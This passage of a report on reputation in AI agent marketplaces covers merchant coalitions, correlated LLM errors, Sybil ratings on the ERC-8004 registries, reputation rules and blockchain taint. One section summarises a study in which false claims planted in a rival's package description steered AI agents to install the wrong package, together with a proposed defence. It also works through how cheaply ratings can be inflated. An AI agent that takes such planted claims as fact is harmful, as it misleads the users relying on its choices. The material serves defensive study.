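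Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected this account. They argued that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition, and that the Maghribis combined informal sanctions with the courts, much as European merchants did. On their reading, Abun faced an accusation in court and was accused of robbing the government, and the traders who rebuked him were 315 miles away, not as far away as Sicily.

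In his reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif says the "court" in Abun's letter is a mistranslation of *majlis*, a word for any hall or courtyard where people gathered. He says Abun only feared trouble with the authorities, and points to complaints in the letters about lost reputation. Abun wrote that nobody in those lands would enter a trading partnership with him.

Greif also accepts that the traders sometimes went to court, which could make cheating public, but he asks how far courts could keep an overseas agent honest. He counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones, in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. An earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, adds that most of Edwards and Ogilvie's examples of traders using courts involved settling the estates of dead traders.

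Counting cases is unlikely to settle the argument. The synagogue kept papers because they might contain the name of God, and people did not deposit them systematically, so Edwards and Ogilvie say they are a poor guide to how often traders used the law. The incomplete record also makes it hard to know how often the threat of a boycott stopped an agent from cheating, since an agent who never cheated would leave no scandal to write about. Abun's case is good evidence that an accusation could lose a trader business with people he had not wronged, but it doesn't measure how much cheating the coalition prevented.

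The case also shows that such refusals can harm someone who may be innocent. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

### Shared mistakes between AI models

Evidence about human borrowers and merchants cannot show whether one AI agent's failure predicts another's, but researchers have begun to measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, which suggests that models may share more of their mistakes as they improve.

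*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a buyer who did not know the answer could not have told which models were right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation comes from the questions themselves, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would make identical errors. Removing questions whose answers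 the models might have seen in training made little difference to the correlation.

Given these results, the retailer has less reason to expect sellers from different deployers to make different honest mistakes. If one company's agents misread a certain kind of address, a rival's agents may misread it too, so switching suppliers may not help. Agents from the same deployer that share a model and instructions should be even more alike, but none of the three papers tested such agents. Kim and colleagues' result is about model developers, and one deployer may use models from several developers.

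A buyer also cannot use the 87% as *s* in the formula for siblings, where *s* is the chance that one agent's misconduct came from something they all share. The 87% is how often models that have already failed give the same wrong answer, not how often one fails given that another has. In the Colombian test, the best model missed 9.5% of the questions, but only 1.6% were missed by all 15 models. So on about five-sixths of the questions the best model missed, at least one other model answered correctly.

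All three papers also tested models on questions, which is different from testing whether they keep promises. None recorded who had deployed or vouched for an agent and then followed its conduct in real deals, so they don't measure how well an agent's associations predict whether it will deliver the work or sell the customers' addresses. To measure that, a marketplace could take an approach like Freedman and Jin's and compare refunds and complaints for similar sellers with and without each kind of association.

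### From people to agents

Screening could work for agents if whoever vouches for the seller's agent knows something the buyer doesn't, as a firm would if it had hired that agent for a year or inspected its configuration. The evidence from people gives this only limited support, since the clearest test found no benefit from screening where the lender already had good information. An AI agent that vouches for another running on a similar model may also approve a faulty list because it would have made the same mistakes.

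The evidence for enforcement is stronger, but enforcement depends on conditions that agents may not meet. The South Africans pressed relatives and colleagues they would see again, and the Philippine borrowers paid in front of their neighbours. An agent has no neighbours, so the pressure has to reach its deployer. The voucher therefore needs both something to lose if the agent cheats and some hold over the deployer, such as business it could take elsewhere. If a voucher stakes $40 on an agent whose deployer it has never dealt with, it has a reason to choose carefully but no means of keeping the deployer honest afterwards. The retailer might recover its $40 from the stake, but it could not expect the seller to behave better.

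## How easily can endorsements be faked?

An endorsement is useful evidence only if honest sellers can get it more easily than frauds can. On the ERC-8004 registries, where agents can look up one another's identities and ratings, submitting a rating typically costs between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, covers every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. By then there were 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

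### What the registries record

Registering an agent creates a token on the blockchain. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services, but many owners never add one. Only about 7% of registered agents had a valid file that named at least one service, whether or not the service worked. The same description of an AI trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations. Owners can also transfer the token, and the ratings go with it, so a fraudster can buy a good record instead of faking one.

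A reviewer rates an agent by submitting a number and up to two tags, such as "uptime" or "quality", from a wallet. The registry rejects ratings from the wallet that owns the agent and from any wallet authorised to manage the agent. It accepts ratings from every other wallet, including one the agent's owner created a minute earlier.

A buyer's agent can ask the registry for an average rating, but it has to list the reviewers to include. CryptoSlate compares the standard to a "shared event rail" on which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can build their own scores. The designers expected new services to rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that this had not happened yet, so the retailer's agent would have to decide for itself which of several thousand unknown wallets to trust.

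### Four conditions for a useful score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings cannot move the average wherever the attacker likes.
3. Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than an attacker can gain by it.

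They concluded that the registries meet none of them. Reviewers use the rating field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Choosing a single tag doesn't solve this, because some reviewers who used the tag "review" on Ethereum scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
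| Agents with a valid file and a named service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no link to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

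Almost no ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had bought anything. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had made a payment of the type x402 uses at any time during the study. Some of the others may have paid from a different wallet or in a different currency. But about 41% of the rated agents on Base had no description file at all, which makes it hard to see how so many customers could have found them.

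### How many ratings it takes

The registry accepts enormous numbers, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average to any level. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants the average to be t. A single rating of this size is enough:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If a data-cleaning agent has ten ratings that average 80, an eleventh rating of 190 raises its average to 90, and an eleventh rating of −800 lowers it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A rival could have reduced that average to zero with one rating of about −155,000.

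A limit of 100 on each rating would prevent this, but the attacker could still submit many top ratings. The number needed, rounded up, is:

k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

For the data-cleaning agent, k is 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90), or ten. Adding ten ratings of 100 to its ten existing ratings, which average 80, would raise its average to 90. The added ratings would cost less than 3 cents on Base and about 55 cents on Ethereum. Reaching 95 would take 30 added ratings. An agent that began with 100 ratings averaging 80 would need 100 more to reach 90 and 300 more to reach 95.

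Few agents have that many. On each blockchain, at least half of the agents with scores out of 100 needed at most one more top rating to reach 90. On Base, one rating costs about a quarter of a cent, far less than the $0.70 in payments that the median agent with traceable income had received. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of a false rating.

### Reviewers who share a funder

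Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each wallet got its first coins. A new wallet can't pay network fees until someone sends it coins, so a person who creates a hundred wallets will often fund them all from one account. If the same account first funded two reviewers, the researchers put them in one group. They also followed longer chains, so if A funded B and B funded C, B and C belong to A's group.

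Flagging reviewers because they share a funder is itself a judgment by association. Honest strangers can share a funder too, because when people buy coins on an exchange and withdraw them to a new wallet, the first funder is usually the exchange. Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step that removes exchanges' wallets, and they don't estimate how many of the reviewers they flagged were independent.

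Platforms that set up agents for their customers could cause the same error. The study found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot had received 6,975 newly registered identities and passed 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. Xiong and colleagues use this to explain why a few accounts seem to own so many agents. They don't report who funded the customers' wallets. But if a platform like this also sent each customer a few coins for fees, thousands of unrelated customers would share a first funder, and the method would flag any of them who left a rating.

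For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 reviewers are Sybils with a common funder. The other 400 are independent, but 280 of them got their first coins from an exchange or platform that also funded other reviewers. The method would flag all 880 reviewers who share a funder, or 88%, which is close to the figure for Base. Nearly a third of those flagged would be independent, and a flag would raise the chance that a reviewer is a Sybil only from 60% to 68%.

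The method can also miss Sybils because it ignores wallets that got their first coins from a smart contract. The study's clearest case of coordination involves 80 such wallets on Base, which one operator funded through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never used again. This uniform behaviour is much stronger evidence of coordination than a shared funder, because customers of the same exchange would have no reason to act so alike.

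Coordinated ratings are not always meant to inflate a score. Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings and recalculated the average for each agent that still had some left. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 points for agents with a valid file and a named service, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to hire. On BSC, the flagged ratings had lowered the typical score by 9 points, and on Base they had made almost no difference. Some of the flagged ratings may come from automated services that score every agent they find. Such ratings would be useless as customer feedback but not necessarily fraudulent.

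The percentages of coordinated reviewers are therefore uncertain, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if half of the flagged ratings on Base were genuine, 46% of all ratings there would still be coordinated. The low cost of a rating and the lack of evidence behind it don't depend on the funding method.

### Honest groups that look like Sybils

Software that searches for Sybils in a network of social links can make a similar mistake. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four such defences. Each starts from one trusted participant and judges the others by how well they are connected to it. SybilGuard, for example, follows random paths through the network from the trusted participant and from a suspect, and accepts the suspect if the paths cross. All four assume that an attacker can create any number of identities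 but get only a limited number of honest participants to link to them.

Viswanath and colleagues found that the four defences, despite their different methods, all pick out the tightly knit group around the trusted participant. This works if honest participants form a single group. But 100 honest data-cleaning firms in another country might trade mostly with one another and have only three links to firms the retailer knows. They would look the same as a fraudster's 100 Sybils with three such links.

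The researchers tested this on an artificial network of 512 honest participants, with 256 Sybils attached by 40 links. They gradually rearranged the honest participants' links to form two separate groups, keeping the total number of links the same. By the end, the defences were little better than chance at ranking Sybils below honest participants. In eight real networks, including scientists' co-authorships and votes on Wikipedia, accuracy also fell as the division into groups became sharper (correlation −0.81).

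Attackers did even better when they could place their links close to the trusted participant. In a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the defences then ranked Sybils above honest students. The researchers had themselves added the Sybils to these networks. According to *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), no study had yet shown that the four defences could find real Sybils.

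Viswanath and colleagues also question whether having several identities is wrong in itself, since people keep separate accounts for work and family. They suggest limiting what extra identities can gain instead of trying to expel them. In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection. AgentValve's limit on honest buyers' losses is an example of Sybil tolerance.

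Under such a limit, the 100 foreign firms would be at a disadvantage. If each of their three links had a capacity of $10, they could have only $30 of sales to the retailer's side of the network outstanding at once. But nobody would label them frauds, and each successful sale would raise their limit. A firm that a detector had wrongly excluded could not make those sales.

### Repairing the ratings

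The live version of ERC-8004 lacks two safeguards that were in its drafts. In Ethereum's first draft, from August 2025, a seller that accepted a task also authorised the customer to leave feedback. In a later draft, Ethereum kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybils could still inflate the ratings of fake agents. Together, the two rules would have stopped a stranger from ruining a seller's average with one huge negative number. But a seller could still have authorised its own accomplices and refused jobs from customers who seemed likely to complain.

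Xiong and colleagues propose several changes for the next version. Two are simple. A standard test would show whether an agent is live, so that directories could hide empty registrations, and each tag would have a fixed unit and range. Some developers have already made similar changes in their own software, including one modified version of the registry that limits ratings to between 0 and 100. The other proposals deal with manipulation more directly, but each has a weakness.

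#### Robust averages

The registry could report the median (the middle rating) instead of the mean. One rating of −155,000 would then have almost no effect on an agent with 1,552 ratings. But a median doesn't protect against someone submitting many ordinary-looking ratings. Suppose all ten of the data-cleaning agent's ratings are 80. Ten ratings of 100 would raise both the median and the mean to 90. An eleventh would raise the median to 100, which the mean would never reach. A median helps only if the registry also limits how many ratings one party can submit. On Base, a single reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

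#### Ratings tied to payments

The registry could accept a rating only from a wallet that had paid the agent. Reviewers can already cite a payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings that cited a payment were flagged as coordinated, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

Xiong and colleagues see this as proof that a claimed payment means nothing, because anyone can fill in the field. But when they looked up the payment codes in 669 of these ratings, all but one matched a payment into the same escrow service. Reviewers may have copied the codes from other people's payments, or Sybils may have made real payments to the agents they rated. Some of the flagged reviewers may also be genuine customers who shared a funder. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Confirming that the reviewer's own wallet had paid the agent would rule out copying.

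Even that check would not stop a seller from paying itself. An accomplice could send the seller $40, leave a top rating, get the money back and pay again from another wallet, so the same $40 could support all ten ratings. Ling and colleagues found that circular payments are already common on x402. If the marketplace kept a 5% fee on each sale, ten false ratings would cost $20 instead of less than 3 cents. Honest sellers would have to pay the fee too, which would take $2 of the $5 profit on a $40 job.

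Xiong and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to ratings of larger transactions, or requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. A stake would deter false ratings, but it might also deter an honest customer from criticising a seller that could afford a long dispute.

#### Caps per funder

A registry could count all reviewers with the same first funder as one, or limit their combined weight. The 80 wallets on Base would then have no more influence than one. This applies Sybil tolerance to ratings, and mistakes do less harm than if the registry deleted the ratings, because a thousand honest customers of one exchange would share a single vote instead of losing their votes. That is still unfair to sellers whose customers mostly use the same exchange. An attacker could also avoid the cap by funding wallets from many sources, though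 opening many exchange accounts takes more effort than creating wallets.

Caps also reduce privacy, because the registry has to know which wallets belong together. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that filtering reviewers already requires them to be identifiable on the blockchain, and that an agent's token, wallet and other identifiers can link its separate activities into one profile. It proposes credentials that let someone prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. A reviewer might use one to prove it was a real customer. Someone would still have to issue the credentials, and a careless issuer could give a fraudster as many as they wanted.

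#### Changes since the launch

The Docs.rs documentation for the software library *erc8004 0.4.0* calls the live rating contract "ReputationRegistryUpgradeable", which suggests that its rules can change without a new registry. Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and included the team's comments in the paper. In May 2026, Tiago Merlini Ferrão published a draft extension on Ethereum's discussion forum about how far agents should trust text they read on a blockchain, but it does not change the rules for ratings.

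*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities on different blockchains so that its ratings on one could be used on the others. Xiong and colleagues want stronger protection against false ratings on each blockchain first, since a fraudster could otherwise collect them where they are cheapest and use them everywhere. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, a good score on one was almost no guide to the score on the other.

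### False claims about rivals

Even perfect ratings would not stop a seller from making false claims about a rival in the description of its own product. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested how such claims affect AI agents that choose between software packages. In one example, a package called connreef had been updated 14 months more recently than its rival, poolwarden, and had 69 times as many weekly downloads. But poolwarden's description falsely stated that connreef's developers had frozen it and that poolwarden was its successor, and the agent installed poolwarden.

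Claims like this led two models to choose the wrong package in 131 of 144 tests. Thirteen other models chose it in 51% of tests, with rates from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for Mistral Nemo. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. A valid digital signature on the dishonest seller's package made little difference. One model still chose that package in 69 of 72 tests, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

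Telling the agent who made the claim did not help either. When Louck and colleagues rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, the false claim still succeeded in all 72 tests. The agent repeated that the claim came from the publisher, then treated it as fact. A warning that nobody had checked such statements reduced the success rate only to 71%.

Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing, meaning it is entitled to make that kind of claim about that subject. A seller has standing to describe its own product, but it can make claims about a rival's product only if the platform has designated it as an authority on the matter. An AI model identifies whom each claim in a description is about, and ordinary software compares the result with the publisher's registered identity. If the publisher lacks standing, the platform removes the sentence before the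 agent chooses. The platform doesn't need to find out whether connreef is really frozen. Requiring reviewers to have paid is similar, because it lets customers rate only sellers they have dealt with.

In a direct test, this procedure stopped 130 of the 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 choices between real packages. The check flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings. One flag was for a package called neo-async, which described itself as faster than its rival, async. Buyers lose such comparisons even when they are true. Two of the other flags were mistakes caused by similar names.

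How much harm a false claim does depends on whether the buyer can check it. When shopping agents had to choose by a visible star rating, false claims changed fewer than 7% of choices. In a different set of shopping tests, a false claim that the cheaper product had been discontinued changed 52% of choices, and nothing in the listing could confirm or refute it. The retailer's agent would be similarly unable to check a seller's claim that its rival leaked a customer list last year.

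That claim might also be true. Louck and colleagues recognise that their rule would suppress an honest security warning from a competitor, so they propose that platforms designate trusted security teams whose warnings could get through. Their rule also allows any claim a seller makes about itself, so a data-cleaning agent could falsely write that 500 retailers use its service. The retailer's agent would have to check the claim with those retailers.

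## Should an agent be blamed for whom it deals with?

Public payment records can show whom a seller has traded with, even when its ratings are worthless. Suppose the retailer's agent finds that the data-cleaning seller once did 30 jobs for a broker that took deposits from other customers and disappeared. The seller completed all 30 and cheated nobody. The retailer might still count those jobs against the seller, either because honest firms tend to avoid crooks or because traders who serve crooks keep them in business.

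Past dealings are a weaker reason to blame an agent than deployment or vouching, because a seller may learn what a customer is like only after the sale.

### Four rules for judging a trader

Biologists and economists study this problem as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a reputation for helping others. In the usual model, participants meet in pairs, and one can help the other by giving up a little. Onlookers then judge whether the participant who had that choice is in good or bad standing. In a market, helping someone corresponds to dealing honestly with them, and refusing to help corresponds to turning them away.

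*Tit for Tattling* (2022) describes image scoring as the simplest rule for onlookers, and standing and stern judging as more nuanced. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) compares them with a harsher rule, shunning. The table shows the reputation a trader gets under each rule.

| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
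|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The rules differ only when a trader's partner is in bad standing. Under image scoring, the trader loses its good standing if it refuses to serve that partner, so a trader that cares about its reputation has a reason to serve everyone. Under simple standing, it keeps its good standing whether it serves or refuses. Under stern judging, it keeps its good standing only if it refuses, and under shunning it loses it either way. If the broker was already in bad standing when the seller worked for it, the seller keeps its good standing under image scoring and simple standing but loses it under stern judging and shunning.

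Suppose a market has one public record, everyone helps agents in good standing and refuses those in bad standing, and a share e of judgments is mistaken. Under stern judging, everyone is following the rule, so only mistakes put anyone in bad standing. A share 1 − e stays in good standing, which is 99% if one judgment in a hundred is wrong.

Shunning works out very differently. Let g be the share of traders in good standing. A trader meets a good partner with probability g, helps, and gets a good mark unless someone makes a mistake. With probability 1 − g it meets a bad partner, and then only a mistake can give it a good mark:

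next g = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e

The share stops changing when 2eg = e, so g settles at one half for any error rate above zero. The error rate affects only how long this takes. With 1% of judgments wrong and everyone good at the start, about 75% are still good after 34 rounds and 57% after 100. Whoever next meets a trader with a bad mark gets one too, even if they refuse to deal.

Image scoring leads to the same equation, since a trader who refuses a bad partner also gets a bad mark. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) derives a more general version. Simple standing keeps a share 1 − e of traders in good standing, as stern judging does. A market can therefore keep nearly everyone in good standing without blaming traders for serving a bad partner, as long as it doesn't blame them for refusing one.

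### When observers disagree

Simple standing and stern judging both belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that Ohtsuki and Iwasa found can sustain cooperation. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, a key assumption behind that result is that a central authority updates each reputation and everyone adopts its verdict, making reputations public. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since worked out exactly which rules are stable when judgments contain errors, again assuming public reputations.

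Agents that keep their own records won't always agree. Suppose the seller refuses to work for the broker, which one retailer thinks is honest and another thinks is a cheat. Under stern judging, the first retailer marks the seller down and the second marks it up. They now disagree about the seller too, and will then disagree about whoever deals with the seller.

Let a be the share of traders on whom two observers agree, and suppose each independently misjudges a share e of what they see. The chance that exactly one of them errs is q = 2e(1 − e). If they agree about the partner, they will agree about the trader unless exactly one errs. If they disagree about the partner, they will agree about the trader only if exactly one errs:

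next a = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

The share of traders on whom the two observers agree also settles at one half, as it would if each judged traders by tossing a coin. With an error rate of 1%, two observers who began in full agreement would agree about only 75% of traders after 17 rounds.

Simple standing is more forgiving here. If the seller helps the broker, both observers approve, whatever they think of the broker, so disagreement can spread only through refusals. This fits the results of the 2017 paper, which simulated participants arranged in a ring. When errors were private, cooperation stayed at its maximum under simple standing but fell to zero under stern judging and shunning. The ranking was different with public information. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) cites an analysis in which players who used stern judging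 were more likely to earn a higher payoff than those who used simple standing.

Even the better rules can fail if observers also miss some of what happens. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites Hilbe and colleagues (2018) for the finding that when information is private, noisy and incomplete, the resulting disagreement can undermine cooperation.

Wu and Silva tested whether software agents could resolve the disagreement by sharing opinions. In their first game, 15 learning agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with partners drawn at random. Without reputations, they always defected. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, no matter how widely they shared opinions. But the training rewarded each agent directly for having a good reputation, so the result doesn't show that agents would cooperate for profit alone.

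In the second game, ten agents harvested apples, which stopped growing back in any area the agents picked bare. Agents could also fire a beam that temporarily removed another from play. Hitting another agent hurt the attacker's reputation only if the target was in good standing. Agents collected the most apples when each shared its opinions with all the others, but the harvest was less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation then had trouble recovering because it became a target for every other agent. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the benefit without the added inequality.

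### The case for spreading blame

One strong argument for blaming a cheat's trading partners is that their business weakens the penalty for cheating. Take the deployer that could save $7,000 by cheating for a month but would lose $12,000 in profit if every buyer then refused to deal with it. If buyers who account for 60% of its sales carry on as before, it loses only $4,800, so cheating pays even if the deployer is certain to be caught. Those buyers may also profit from the scandal, since a seller with few other customers will accept a lower price.

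The economist Michihiro Kandori gave this argument a formal basis in 1992. In one of Kandori's schemes, every participant is publicly labelled innocent or guilty, and the label changes automatically with their conduct. Someone who fails to punish a guilty partner becomes guilty too, so buyers have a reason to give up the cheap deal. Kandori also studied contagion, in which anyone who has been cheated stops cooperating with all partners, innocent or not. Contagion can deter cheating where nobody can identify the cheat, but a single offence can end cooperation throughout the community.

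Blame can also spread far. If the seller is guilty for serving the broker, then so is a retailer that hires the seller, and so is anyone who trades with the retailer. If each trader has ten regular partners, blame may reach 10 traders at the first step, 100 at the second and 1,000 at the third. Almost all of the deterrent comes from the first step, because the cheat would lose the business of those 10 traders.

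What the seller knew also matters. Blaming it for jobs it did before anyone had exposed the broker only gives it a reason to avoid unfamiliar customers altogether. The retailer's agent can compare the payment dates with the date of the exposure and count only later dealings. A buyer can adopt this policy alone, but if many buyers agree to refuse a seller, competition law may apply.

### Why permanent exclusion can backfire

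Excluding cheats depends on victims reporting them. Ali and Miller (2016) prove in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that victims may prefer to stay silent if exclusion is permanent.

In their example, three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times. When two of them meet, each chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². Both gain if both work, but someone who shirks still benefits from the other's effort. Nobody outside the pair sees what happened. Each person can tell others about past meetings and may leave things out, but can't make anything up.

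Each pair meets at rate λ, and people discount the future at rate r. If only Bob punishes Ann for cheating him, the pair can sustain an effort of λ/r. If everyone had to reveal everything, Ann would lose Carol's cooperation too, and the threat would sustain an effort of 2λ/r.

Now suppose people choose what to reveal, and the three have been working at an effort of 13. Ann cheats Bob, who then meets Carol. If Bob tells her, both will exclude Ann for good. Bob and Carol can then work only with each other, and can sustain an effort of just 10. This is worth 10 + 10² = 110 to Bob. If he says nothing, Carol will still put in 13, and he can shirk and collect 13 + 13² = 182.

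Bob therefore keeps quiet and cheats Carol. He would do so at any effort above 10, so permanent exclusion cannot sustain more cooperation than each pair could manage alone. Ali and Miller prove this for three or more participants.

Forgiveness changes Bob's calculation. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can look forward to working with her again. Cheating Carol would put that off, because Bob would have to wait for his own readmission. With n participants, Ali and Miller show that temporary exclusion can do strictly better than permanent exclusion if:

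r < 2λ(n − 3)

The condition requires at least four participants, who must meet often enough or care enough about the future. In this scheme, each cheat returns at a separate, random time. If they all returned together, the scheme would be no better than leaving each pair to itself.

Bob hides the truth because he can cheat Carol next. A retailer that only buys data cleaning cannot cheat other retailers this way, so the result applies mainly to agents that both buy and sell. Temporary exclusion also has to be worse for a cheat than starting again under a new name.

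Ali and Miller found that permanent exclusion does work if everyone can see when two people meet, because Bob and Ann can't pretend that a meeting never took place. Payments on a public blockchain seem to meet this condition. But if people can verify only when a meeting happened, both the cheat and the victim may prefer to report that all went well. The blockchain can show that the retailer paid $40, but not whether the list came back clean.

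### How far stolen money carries its taint

Cryptocurrency users have had to decide how far blame should extend along a chain of payments. Someone may receive coins that a thief stole several owners ago, and the blockchain records every transfer since. Software can trace the stolen coins forward under three rules.

Suppose a wallet receives one stolen coin, then nine clean ones, and pays one coin to each of ten people. Each person mixes that coin with nine clean coins of their own.

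| Rule | How it treats mixed money | The ten coins paid out | The 100 coins after the second mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Any taint makes the whole amount tainted | All ten tainted | All 100 tainted |
| Haircut | Every coin takes an equal share of the taint | Each 10% tainted | Each 1% tainted |
| First in, first out (FIFO) | Coins leave in the order they arrived | One tainted, nine clean | One tainted, 99 clean |

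The poison rule multiplies the amount of money counted as stolen, while the haircut rule keeps the total constant but divides it among ever more people. *Tendrils of Crime* (Ahmed-Rengers, Shumailov and Anderson, 2019) applied both rules to a couple of major thefts from 2014. By 2017, more than 90% of active Bitcoin wallets were tainted, too many for the label to help anyone choose a trading partner.

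Anderson, Shumailov and Ahmed, in *Making Bitcoin Legal*, took the FIFO rule from Clayton's case, an 1816 English judgment about which deposits a failed bank had paid back. They applied the haircut and FIFO rules to 132 well-known Bitcoin crimes. A 2012 theft of 46,653 bitcoin from the company Linode tainted 2,694,051 addresses under the haircut rule and 371,544 under FIFO. For all 132 crimes together, about 72% of accounts with money in them had no taint under FIFO, compared with fewer than 24% under the haircut rule.

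FIFO affects fewer people, but which people it affects depends on their place in the queue. The person who received the first coin from the wallet may be just as innocent as the other nine. English law has a better test for ordinary money. Anderson and colleagues explain that a shopper who gets a £10 note in change owns it, even if someone stole it from a bank last year, because the shopper accepted it in good faith and gave something of value for it. The buyer of a stolen horse doesn't have this protection. The researchers suggest that governments could extend it to people who buy bitcoin in good faith from regulated exchanges, and make the exchanges refund victims of theft. The cost would then fall on firms able to check.

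Another option is to ignore small traces. *A Private Smart Wallet with Probabilistic Compliance* (2025) raises the question of whether taint below, say, 1% of an amount should count. Under the haircut rule, one more round of mixing in the example would reduce the taint on every coin to 0.1%, so later recipients could ignore it. But a thief with enough clean coins could exploit the threshold by mixing each stolen coin with 100 clean ones, which brings the taint just under 1%, and then spending them all.

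### The Tornado Cash payments

In August 2022 someone showed how easily a rule like poison can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a fixed amount in a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. On 8 August the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted the service. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019 (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*).

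Within days, an unknown user began sending small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to people who hadn't asked for it, a practice called dusting. ForkLog lists the head of the exchange Coinbase and the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon among the recipients. Blockworks' *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’* reports that more than 600 addresses each received 0.01 ether, or about $19, but the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun posted that he received 0.1. The larger figure is more likely, because the smallest ether pool on Tornado Cash holds deposits of 0.1.

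Sun then found that the website of Aave, a lending service, had blocked his wallet. Aave screened visitors with data from the analytics company TRM Labs, which identified every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including those that had merely received dust. CryptoSlate's *Aave confirms TRM Labs API blocked “dusted” Ethereum wallets* reports that Aave restored access. Aave later said that the data had been correct but that its website had applied it wrongly. The mistake was therefore to refuse wallets because of an association they really had.

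*Liquefaction* (2024) points out that most blockchains give users no way to refuse a transfer. It describes a wallet that can't spend a deposit until its owner approves it, so the owner can prove they never had access to unwanted money. A rival could make a seller's agent look bad by sending it 10 cents from a notorious wallet. A buyer that judges sellers by their past dealings should therefore count only those the seller chose, such as payments it sent or jobs it delivered.

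On 13 September, OFAC answered questions about the dusting, in which a stranger had sent each recipient at most a couple of hundred dollars. Its reply, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022), said that the rules "technically" applied to the payments, but that OFAC would not prioritise pursuing recipients who reported them late, provided they had no other link to sanctions. Ropes & Gray, in *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*, interprets this to mean that recipients still had to file a report and might need a licence to use the money.

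The sanctions did not last. A federal appeals court ruled on 26 November 2024 that smart contracts nobody can alter are not "property" under the relevant law, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. OFAC (2025) published notice of the service's removal from the blacklist, dated 21 March.

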